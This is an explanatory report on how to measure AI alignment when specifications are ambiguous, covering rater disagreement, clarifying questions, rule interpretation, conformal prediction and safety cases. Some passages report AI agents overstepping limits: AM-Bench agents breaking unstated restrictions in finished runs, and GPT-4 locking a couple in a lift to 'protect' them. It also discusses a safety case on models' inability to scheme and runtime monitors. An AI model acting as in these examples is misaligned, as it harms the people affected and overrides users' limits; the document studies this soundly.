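Suppose 90 of 100 pictures leave no doubt and *η* is 0.7 for the other ten. The Bayes error is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. More training can't reduce it, but a sharper camera or a second frame can, because either changes the inputs.

Researchers can estimate *η* from the share of labellers who say "pedestrian". *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines two problems with this method. One is that with few labellers, the minority's share tends to be too low. If *η* is 0.5, three labellers can only split three to nothing or two to one, so the minority's share averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. This bias shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. For 10,000 pictures with about 50 labels each, the paper proves that it is below 0.3 percentage points.

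The estimate can also be too high if the labellers had less information than the people who supplied the correct answers. This happened with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures whose original labels were about as reliable as if people had seen the pictures at full size. Researchers later asked around 50 people to label each shrunken version, and they often disagreed. Their votes implied a Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate that a model had already achieved at telling animals from other things. Since no classifier can beat the true Bayes error, the estimate had to be too high. Ushio and colleagues correct such estimates by adjusting the votes to match a set of known labels. They prove that the correction works with enough data, provided that the votes correctly rank the pictures by how likely each is to show an animal.

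Even a correct Bayes error limits only how often a classifier can be right, so an assessor could still show beyond reasonable doubt that the best detector in the example above errs on 3% of pictures. A wrong label may also be harmless. If the car brakes for all ten doubtful shapes, it will stop for about seven people and three plastic bags, and hit nobody. The Bayes error limits safety only when no single action is acceptable under both labels, for instance when another car is so close behind that braking for a plastic bag would cause a crash.

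The formula also assumes that each picture has a right answer, even if nobody can tell what it is. Suppose everyone can see the child on the scooter clearly, and 70% call the child a pedestrian while 30% say "rider". Putting 0.7 into the formula again gives an error of 0.3 for that picture. But a detector that labels the child a pedestrian is using the word as most people do, so the 0.3 measures the share of people who use it differently, not how often the detector misjudges the scene.

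### People judging AI answers

How often people agree when judging what an AI wrote depends a great deal on the question they are asked. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people from a group of six checked each of 90 responses for a specific violation, and they agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation with an AI, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the turns.

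These figures are closer than they look, because five people all agree less often than two do. If each rater independently gives the usual answer 76% of the time, all five will give it in only about 25% of cases. Even so, the pairs checking for one named violation agreed more often than group size alone would explain. A narrow question probably leaves less room for interpretation, but it also misses anything not on the list of violations.

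Kappa can mislead here too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether AI models had carried out the required steps of a legal analysis. They agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.14, because the models nearly always carried out the steps and the raters nearly always said yes. Two people who say yes to 98% of items at random will agree on about 96% of them by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. A low kappa can therefore come from a question with an obvious answer, so readers also need the raw percentage of agreement.

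Raters may also disagree because they haven't followed the text they were given. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that people given long definitions of content categories often fell back on intuition. AI models followed the same definitions more faithfully, and most of their remaining disagreements involved conversations covered by more than one provision. Disagreement among people can therefore make a spec look vaguer than it is. However, people's intuitions may be better evidence of what they want than the definitions are.

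All of these studies count how often raters give the same verdict on one response. *Hidden Consensus* examines whether several responses to the same prompt can be acceptable. Its 20 participants were Malaysians from different ethnic groups and regions. The researchers used local online discussions to write prompts on topics where people's backgrounds might affect which replies they accept. Three AI models each replied to every prompt. Three participants then marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the replies, including all or none.

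On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each approved by two or more of the three raters. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people think of 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others of 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, and a reply that gave and explained both dates would probably satisfy everyone, so the ambiguity comes from the wording of the question.

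The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems because it mostly reflects how readily participants accepted replies. They accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted a given reply about 72% of the time, and roughly 80% of prompts would have had at least two such replies. The participants' written reasons suggest that they did not answer at random, but the figure would have been about the same if they had.

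A prompt with two acceptable replies isn't contested if everyone accepts both. To estimate *c*, we would need to know how often the three raters disagreed about the same reply. Based on the published totals, this could have happened for anywhere from 22% to 78% of the replies.

Even an exact figure would include slips and misunderstandings. The researchers could help separate these out by showing each rater the reasons the others wrote and asking for a second verdict. That would be a small version of the test for task-inherent ambiguity, in which informed judges argue until they stop changing their minds.

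## Do clarifying questions and more detailed rules remove the ambiguity?

Raters may disagree about a reply because they don't know what the user wanted. An AI system can ask the user, and a developer can give the system more detailed rules. Both remedies work well when somebody already knows the right answer but hasn't stated it.

### Questions that separate the candidates

With the tool TiCoder, programmers clarify what they want by answering questions about particular inputs. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a program that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The program should clearly accept "aa_bb", but the request doesn't make clear whether it should accept "aa_bb_cc".

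TiCoder first has a language model write many candidate programs and many tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. It then runs every program on every test and looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test scores

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

With 100 programs, a test that 50 pass scores 1, while a test that 90 pass scores 0.11. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test, the user says whether the proposed output is right, and TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with the answer. If each question halved the number of programs, seven questions would reduce 100 to one.

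The user doesn't have to foresee the ambiguity, because differences between the programs reveal it. But if every program misreads the request in the same way, no test distinguishes them and TiCoder has no basis for a question.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 people, who had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder, and 84% of the time when they first answered two yes-or-no questions, which removed one or two of the wrong programs. Most of the participants were PhD students, though Lahiri calls them professional developers.

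In another version, participants had to supply the correct output themselves. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder proposed 0 as the output for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw it agreed, but when it left the output blank, half of the participants wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

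The researchers wanted participants to understand exactly what each program should do, and explained the instructions to anyone who asked. The study therefore shows that questions help people recognise a program that does what they want, but not that questions help them decide what they want.

Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never makes mistakes, with answers taken from a reference solution. On 427 short Python problems, one yes-or-no question raised the success rate of a version of GPT-4 from 67% to 82%, and four more questions raised it only to 84%. For about 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 programs was correct, so no number of questions could have helped.

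### Do AI agents ask?

AI agents, which use software tools for multi-step tasks, often receive vague instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave models shortened descriptions of 500 software problems, and the models did not ask for the missing details unless the prompt told them to. More recent agents sometimes ask unprompted, but they often don't ask when it matters most.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. They removed one part of the instructions at a time or made it vague: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. They then judged all 20,160 runs against the complete instructions.

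| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that didn't know the limits finished about as often as agents with complete instructions, but they broke a limit in every run they finished. People often leave out restrictions, as Alice did when she didn't think to warn her robot about lava, so it is reasonable to hold agents to unstated limits, even if it may seem harsh.

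How often agents asked clarifying questions depended largely on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the information it receives. When instructions were unclear, agents asked in about one in ten runs with three of the four harnesses, and in about one in four with the other.

Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of good answers by replacing each run in which the agent asked one with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. The share of runs that did both rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. This is probably because an agent without a goal soon gets stuck, while an agent that doesn't know about a restriction has no obvious reason to stop.

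An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice that a request is vague. Reading an assumption takes the user less effort than answering a question, but the user has to read it before the agent does anything irreversible.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain when developers tell them to ask clarifying questions. Its 100 tasks are based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions another AI model that plays the client, and then writes the software without further help. Without questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all its tests on 6% of the tasks. This rose to 49% with questions and to 75% when the agent had the complete requirements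 from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, questions closed more than half of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that Li and colleagues compared, reaching 67% after asking questions. Depending on the model, agents still misstated 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

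The simulated client knew every requirement. Li and colleagues also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively, and used the final version of any requirement a real client had changed. These choices make sense for a test of software skills, but they leave out clients who don't know what they want. In the original conversations, on average about three in ten of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. Some of those clients may still have been working out what they wanted.

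### When nobody can give the answer

*RealSWE* (2026) notes that users sometimes leave out what a program should do because it is unclear to them too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies separately whether users can answer a question and whether the answer would help. A user with no settled view may still reply, because people tend to answer when asked. The daughter might tell the assistant that her father's safety comes first, then say the opposite a week later. If the assistant treated her first reply as the missing part of the specification, it would be more certain about what she wanted than she was.

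Even if the daughter is sure of her answer, the assistant learns only what she wants, and her father wants something else. The assistant could ask him too and learn exactly how they disagree, but it would still have to decide what to say to her.

An AI sometimes has no time to ask a clarifying question. A self-driving car, for example, can't ask its passengers whether to brake for a squirrel. Its developers could ask people in advance what it should do, but they would have to turn the answers into general rules, and someone would then have to interpret those rules.

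### Can a program check the rule?

One way to avoid interpretation is to write rules that a simple program can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts the condition that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with the condition that a disclosure is adequate, which needs judgement. Many rules contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count the days, but somebody has to judge which conflicts are material.

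Rhodes tested whether AI models can distinguish conditions that a fixed procedure can check from those that need judgement. Four models labelled 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use. Rhodes repeated the tests under different instructions, which produced about 22,000 labels in total.

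Each pair of models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a kappa between 0.92 and 0.99, but on the regulatory text kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions checkable, while Llama 3.1 called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. These two models seem to have ranked the conditions in much the same order but used different cutoffs for "checkable".

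Rhodes denies that the disagreement reflects reasonable doubt, because the models gave confident and opposite answers. That is weak evidence, since they were told not to hedge. Rhodes also found that some models changed their labels when a condition was reworded but kept the same meaning. GPT-4o did this for 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones. This is better evidence that the models are unreliable, although a small change in wording is also most likely to change a verdict in a borderline case. Rhodes concedes that some of the conditions have no correct label.

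Rhodes rewrote the instructions to explain the distinction better, adding a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA, but stayed at 33% for the credit agent.

With the more detailed instructions, the models unanimously agreed on labels for 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them. Their labels matched the reference for 41 of the 71, slightly more than the 35 matched by a majority vote before the change. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have matched 53. Where the models had agreed without the extra detail, their shared label was right 89% of the time.

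Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones. The models reached agreement on a partly different set of conditions, and 76% of the new agreements matched the reference labels, compared with 58% for the first set of examples. A developer who had tried only one set would have seen disagreement fall and might have concluded that the rule was now clear, without seeing how much the accuracy of the agreements depended on the choice of examples.

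All these accuracy figures rely on reference labels that a language model assigned to the regulatory text. Rhodes repeated the basic comparison on 53 FINRA rules that one person had labelled, and the models' agreement was again poor, but this check didn't cover the more detailed instructions. The four models were fairly old by 2026. Rhodes works for a company, Confidential Core AI, and uses the results to argue for a checking procedure Rhodes designed. Rhodes also reports that the procedure missed one of its targets.

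Models can also agree on a wrong label without any extra instructions. All four called 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions checkable, but according to the reference labels, seven of those needed judgement. For example, one rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program could read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the program would only confirm the agent's own account.

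### Borrowing from the courts

Legal systems have long dealt with rules that people read differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying two legal methods to AI. In the first, government agencies turn vague laws into more precise regulations, and in the second, judges follow conventions about how to read a text.

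Their opening example shows why developers might want such methods. They had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. When the model received news that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, it decided to lock a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five AI judges decided whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of them.

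They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 1 bit when 12 judges split six to six, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and zero when they all agree. They first left the rules unchanged and told the judges how to read them, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. For the five rules that divided the judges most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges got no such guidance. Which guidance helped depended on the rule.

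The second method rewrites the rule. One AI model proposes new wordings, and another applies each wording in 12 different ways, each based on a legal approach to interpretation. The researchers keep the wording with the lowest average entropy. They also asked seven people whether the meaning had changed, and selected revisions in which most of them saw no substantial shift. These are two of the results:

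| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |

The first revision makes the rule clearer by requiring less. A soup recipe does not promote torture, so it plainly obeys the revised rule. But it does not oppose torture either, so judges could disagree about whether it obeys the original. He et al. recognise that forbidding approval is different from requiring condemnation, and that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

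The revision is an improvement if the author meant only to forbid approval of torture. But if the author wanted models to speak out against torture, the new wording makes it easier to show that a model complies with the wrong rule. Low entropy is compatible with either intention, so someone has to ask the author which one they meant.

### What uniform verdicts can hide

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to work out what the term should mean. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", because a law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case,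 but a yes or no from the model would hide that.

On this view, disagreement among judges about what benefits humanity shows that they face a choice between values, which reasonable people would make differently. Training or instructing all the judges to choose the same way would not remove that choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think complete agreement might even be worse, because it would look as if only one reading were correct.

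This is a good objection to treating agreement as proof of clarity. But disagreement among five AI judges doesn't prove that values are in conflict either. The judges may differ over whether an ordinary reply about soup "indicates a desire" for anything, and He and colleagues would be right to clear up that kind of disagreement. If the dispute is about what humanity needs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be right to preserve it. We can't tell which kind we have from the 85% figure, but we might from the judges' reasons. That is how Zhang and colleagues found, in their stress test of model specs, that judges were using different meanings of "factual".

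Definitions have limits too. A developer can specify whether "harmful" covers physical, emotional or reputational harm, but as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, people may still disagree about how much emotional harm justifies removing a post. A numerical threshold on a scale of harm would settle that, but people could then dispute the threshold or the scores.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. They suggest ways to keep the choice visible, such as showing users several interpretations side by side. They describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system refers the case to the people who write the policy. The instability that Rhodes observed thus serves as a warning, but the system would miss any case in which the model always makes the same disputable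 choice.

### Leaving it to the model's judgement

Some developers deliberately leave part of the specification open. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec relies on models to judge well in cases their instructions don't cover. An early constitution from Anthropic, which He and colleagues quote, similarly instructed a model to prefer the answer more typical of a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person".

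Lawyers call such an instruction a standard, as opposed to a rule. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers can know what it forbids before they set off. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, because somebody has to decide what it requires in each situation. The standard covers fog, ice and a street full of children without mentioning them, so it copes better with cases nobody foresaw. He and colleagues also note that open wording lets lawmakers adapt to change and makes it easier for people with different views to pass a law.

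Standards may also make drivers more careful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that removing some road markings and signals can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers pay more attention to one another. The *AM-Bench* results on ambiguous limits give little reason to assume that vaguer instructions would make an AI model more careful.

Compliance with a broad standard is harder to check than compliance with a precise rule. A police officer with a radar gun can show that a driver broke a speed limit of 30. To show that the driver was going too fast for the fog, the officer has to defend a judgement that the driver can dispute. Similarly, an assessor who disagrees with a model's answer under a broad standard can't easily tell whether the model violated the standard or made a different but permissible choice. A new version of the model may also judge differently even if the standard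 hasn't changed.

Courts make standards more predictable by publishing their reasons, following earlier decisions and letting people appeal. He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in the methods developers use to train models on written principles. A developer could publish decisions on difficult cases, with reasons, and assessors could then check whether a model follows them. Examples with obvious answers, which Mowshowitz complained about in OpenAI's revision, would not help much with this.

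Published decisions would make a model's behaviour easier to check in similar cases, but someone would still have to make the first decision. If the care assistant's only instruction was to answer as a wise person would, its assessor would have to decide whether a wise person would recommend moving the father. His family and the judges already disagree on that question.

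## What can still be shown when ambiguity remains?

An assessor who can't settle the father's case can still measure how often such cases arise and how the assistant handles them. Suppose the assessor draws 3,000 of the care assistant's answers at random, and a panel judges each one under every admissible reading of the specification. The panel finds 2,700 answers right on every reading, 30 wrong on every reading and 270 contested. So *a* is 90%, *b* is 1% and *c* is 9%, and the assistant's alignment lies between 90% and 99%.

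The 90% is an estimate from a sample. Its margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. A sample a hundred times larger would cut this to 0.1 points, but the range from 90% to 99% would stay 9 points wide.

The developer can narrow the range by changing the assistant's behavior. Suppose that in 180 of the 270 contested cases, the assistant learns to set out both options and explain why people disagree, and that this response is acceptable under every reading of the specification.

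| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Alignment lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers | 90% ± 1.1 | 1% | 9% | 90% and 99% |
| 300,000 answers | 90% ± 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 90% and 99% |
| 3,000 answers, better conduct | 96% ± 0.7 | 1% | 3% | 96% and 99% |

The floor therefore depends on how the system behaves as well as on the task. In some of the last 90 cases, the assistant may have missed the conflict, and more training could help. Changes in behavior can't lower the floor any further once no response could satisfy every reading in any of the remaining contested cases.

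The same model can also behave differently in different products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical assistants built on one model. One answers a question about drug interactions at once, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone can't distinguish them. In an experiment with three models, a prompt telling each model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and left another's unchanged. Evaluators therefore have to measure the contested share for each combination of model and product.

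No panel of people could judge 300,000 answers on every reading of the specification, so the developer would probably use an AI judge for most of them and check it against people. The usual check, which compares the judge's answers with forced yes-or-no labels, can lead the developer to pick the wrong judge. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model that did best against those labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. When both answers are reasonable, people and AI judges may choose between them in different ways, and the usual check counts the difference as an error.

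### Limits that every reading shares

People who disagree about the father can agree that the assistant must not invent a law or advise the daughter to lock him in. Let *Φ*₁ to *Φ*ₖ be the admissible readings again, and *L* a limit. Every reading shares the limit if

*Φ*₁ ∨ *Φ*₂ ∨ … ∨ *Φ*ₖ ⇒ *L*

where ∨ means "or". Any output that is right on at least one reading then respects the limit, so an output that breaks it belongs to *b*. A conservative condition works in the opposite direction, since meeting it guarantees that an output is right, while respecting *L* only rules out one way of being wrong.

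Engineers can enforce such limits on a machine even when they can't define good behaviour for it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an arrangement called Simplex for cars and drones. A learned controller runs the vehicle while a monitor checks for violations of the safety constraints, and a verified controller takes over if the monitor detects one. This works without a specification of good driving, but it relies on the monitor detecting the violation, which depends on the sensor data.

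Language model developers have concentrated on catastrophes. One influential framework for safety arguments counts harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Few people would accept a reading of "aligned" that allowed that. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this threshold leaves out many harms, such as the psychological harm a sycophantic model may do without killing anyone. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions. Limits that everyone accepts are likely to rule out only the most serious harms.

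### Relations between outputs

Software testers often have to test programs without knowing the right outputs. An "oracle" is whatever they use to decide whether a test has passed, and the "oracle problem" is the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that labelled answers are the most natural oracle, but that developers who build on an existing language model usually have none.

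Metamorphic testing replaces the labels with an expected relation between the outputs for related inputs. Under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, for example, moving a picture by one pixel should not change a pedestrian detector's answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool for testing language models this way and notes that testers can apply the same relation to many inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,267 test runs with the tool on GPT-4 and two other models. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that about 60% were true positives. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method when applied to language. For instance, a small change of wording can change what a sentence means, in which case the answer should change too.

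A relation can be wrong even for a precise format. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI-written test for a program that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test assumed that adding spaces at the end of a file makes no difference, but it does in certain blocks of text, so the test raised false alarms. ChatGPT fixed the test for the kind of input it had been shown, but other false alarms remained.

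The care assistant's developer could use matched prompts, which differ only in something that no admissible reading treats as relevant, such as whether a son or a daughter is asking. Suppose the assistant's recommendation changes in 12 of 100 pairs. On any reading that permits only one of the two recommendations in each of those pairs, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the assessor doesn't need to know which. If all 200 answers are contested, the assistant can be right on at most 188 of them on any such reading, so the true upper limit is lower than *a* + *c*.

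If a reading of the specification permits either recommendation, neither answer is wrong on its own, but treating sons and daughters differently might still be wrong. The larger weakness, which the pixel rule shares, is that an assistant would pass every test of this kind if it recommended a care home to every family.

### Conduct in contested cases

Judges who can't agree on the right recommendation may still agree on whether the assistant flagged the disagreement, referred the family to someone else or suggested a step they could undo, such as a two-week trial stay that the father could end.

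People seem to recognise reliably when an AI agent has abstained. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. Three people labelled 200 responses according to whether the agent had abstained, and all three agreed on 91.5% of them (kappa 0.87). An AI judge differed from the majority on four responses, each of which it labelled an abstention when most of the people did not. All three people had co-written the paper, but in a separate round the judge also matched the human majority on 78 of 80 responses.

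The AI judge initially failed to count it as abstention when an agent blocked the risky step of a task but completed the safe ones, so the researchers added this case to the guidelines. Partial abstention would suit the care assistant, which could compare the costs of two homes and explain how to request an assessment, but leave the decision to the family.

People can agree that an agent held back and still disagree about whether it should have. An assistant that flagged a dispute in every answer would get full marks for flagging, so an assessor also has to count how often it flags one in clear cases. There is little evidence to draw on. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

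Perception software can do the equivalent of flagging by reporting its uncertainty to the rest of the system. Zheng and colleagues want a car's perception software to output "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, so that the planning software doesn't treat a guess as a fact. The car can then slow down for an unidentified shape, and speed up again if it turns out to be a plastic bag. But this works only if the software detects its uncertainty, and it may misclassify a shape with high confidence.

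### Abstaining with a guarantee

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by returning several labels instead of one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how many to return. Suppose a program estimates the probability of each skin condition from a picture. The developer runs it on 99 pictures with known diagnoses, notes the probability it gave each correct diagnosis, and uses the tenth-lowest as a cut-off. For a new picture, the program lists every condition whose estimated probability is at least the cut-off.

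If the new picture comes from the same supply as the other 99, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the cut-off only in the lowest ten places, so the list contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. This is true even if the program is bad, although a bad program will need long lists. In general, with *n* pictures and an allowed error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score in place *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down.

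The method needs known diagnoses, but doctors may not agree on any. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied a program that chose among 419 skin conditions using pictures that several dermatologists had assessed. Developers usually keep only the diagnosis with the most support. Under this practice, if the experts' support for two conditions is split 60 to 40, a list containing only the first counts as completely correct, although it leaves out 40% of expert opinion.

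Stutz and colleagues set a coverage target of 73%. Lists that met the target when scored against the winning diagnoses covered only 62% of the experts' combined opinion, and in one case left out melanoma, which experts had included. They then replaced each winning diagnosis with ten labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' support. The new lists covered 73% of that opinion but averaged 4.57 conditions, up from 2.66.

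They proved a weaker guarantee than the results they observed. With several random labels per picture, the guarantee drops from 1 − *α* to 1 − 2*α*, or from 73% to 46%. Using a single label per picture restores the full guarantee but makes the results vary more from one draw to the next. A third version comes close to the full guarantee by setting aside some of the pictures to correct the calculation. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes another way to handle several expert labels.

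All these guarantees concern the experts' combined opinion, and somebody has to choose the rule for combining it. They also hold only on average over all pictures. Suppose a clinic lets the program answer alone when its list has one condition, and sends the other patients to a doctor. If the lists miss the diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 400 lists have a single entry, all 100 misses could be among those 400. The program would then be wrong in a quarter of the cases it handled alone, without violating its 90% guarantee. The clinic would have to measure that error rate separately.

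Uncertain labels also distort comparisons between programs and people. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), even an independent expert scores worse when the reference answers are very uncertain, so a low score on those cases doesn't show that a program is incompetent. Scores are easier to interpret if the developer reports clear and uncertain cases separately.

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI judges that choose the best of several answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the answers to a short list that very probably contains the one people prefer. This assumes that there is one such answer, but for the three replies to the daughter, the winner depended on whether the developers counted majorities or Borda scores.

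### A driver's test for values

Instead of judging outputs one at a time, an assessor could try to test the values behind them. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a kind of driving test, a short set of questions that any robot could take. They treat a human's reward function as the ground truth and call a robot *ε*-aligned if, in every situation,

best achievable reward − reward the robot achieves ≤ *ε*

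with both rewards measured by the human's function. Alignment is exact when *ε* is zero.

In one example, a robot crosses an island made of coloured squares. The human's reward is 50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square of water. The robot has its own reward for each colour, which the human can't see. The human shows the robot two routes at a time and asks which it prefers, and each answer rules out some of the rewards it might have. One question checks that the robot would rather finish than wander over more white squares, and another that it would rather cross white squares than water. Brown and colleagues prove that any robot that passes both will choose the best route from every square. Two questions are enough because the human only needs to know whether the robot's rewards lead to the right behaviour, not exactly what they are.

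The proof assumes that the robot consistently pursues some reward based on the same features the human uses, and that its answers reveal its real preferences. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, the tester cannot verify exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same square. Another theorem is that two specially built environments are enough to test a robot for an infinite family of environments. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do there.

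Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. When a simulated human supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

An assessor facing several admissible readings could write a test for each and require the robot to pass them all. In the father's case, the daughter's reward function favours the move and his favours staying, so a robot that passes her test must fail his. The assessor could drop that question and keep those on which they agree, such as whether an option that respected his wishes and kept him safe would be better than either. A robot that passed this shorter test would have the values the two share, but the assessor would not know how it treats their dispute.

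### Stating the contested share in an assurance case

Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. British nuclear engineers have used them since 1965, and developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt them. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, distinguishes three arguments that developers can make in a safety case: that the system is incapable of causing harm, that outside controls prevent it from causing harm, or that people can trust it not to. The third is the most vulnerable to ambiguity. The first two need a definition of harm, but showing that people can trust a system in its role also requires stating what that role involves. *Alignment Plausibility* describes the third argument as the one the field is least equipped to make.

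*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) covers only egregious harm and concentrates on low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't cause such harm and the average over many actions is what matters. In such a setting, a developer can use the finding that alignment lies between 96% and 99%. Where a single action could be disastrous, the average is of little use, and the developer would need to know which actions fall in the contested 3%.

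Safety cases can include unresolved doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and resolve as many as they can, though some doubt usually remains. But listing a doubt doesn't deal with it. Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. It identified important defeaters itself but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case while its defeaters are unmitigated. It recommends that someone assess, communicate and accept the risk behind each remaining doubt.

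The developer of the care assistant could meet that standard by claiming less and documenting the rest. After the change in the assistant's conduct, the case might contain these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | At least 95% of answers are right on every listed reading |
| Second claim | At most 1.4% of answers are wrong on every listed reading |
| Assumptions | The list of readings, who drew it up, and that future conversations will resemble the sample |
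| Open deficit | About 3% of answers are contested, with examples of each dispute |
| Mitigation | What the assistant does when it recognises a dispute, and how often it fails to |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the deficit, for whom, and when they will review it |

The percentages in the two claims allow for sampling error. If the main claim were "the assistant is aligned", the contested 3% would be an unresolved reason to doubt it. The narrower claim can be true whichever reading is correct. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on a series of American workshops, likewise called for explicit statements of what assurance does and does not guarantee.

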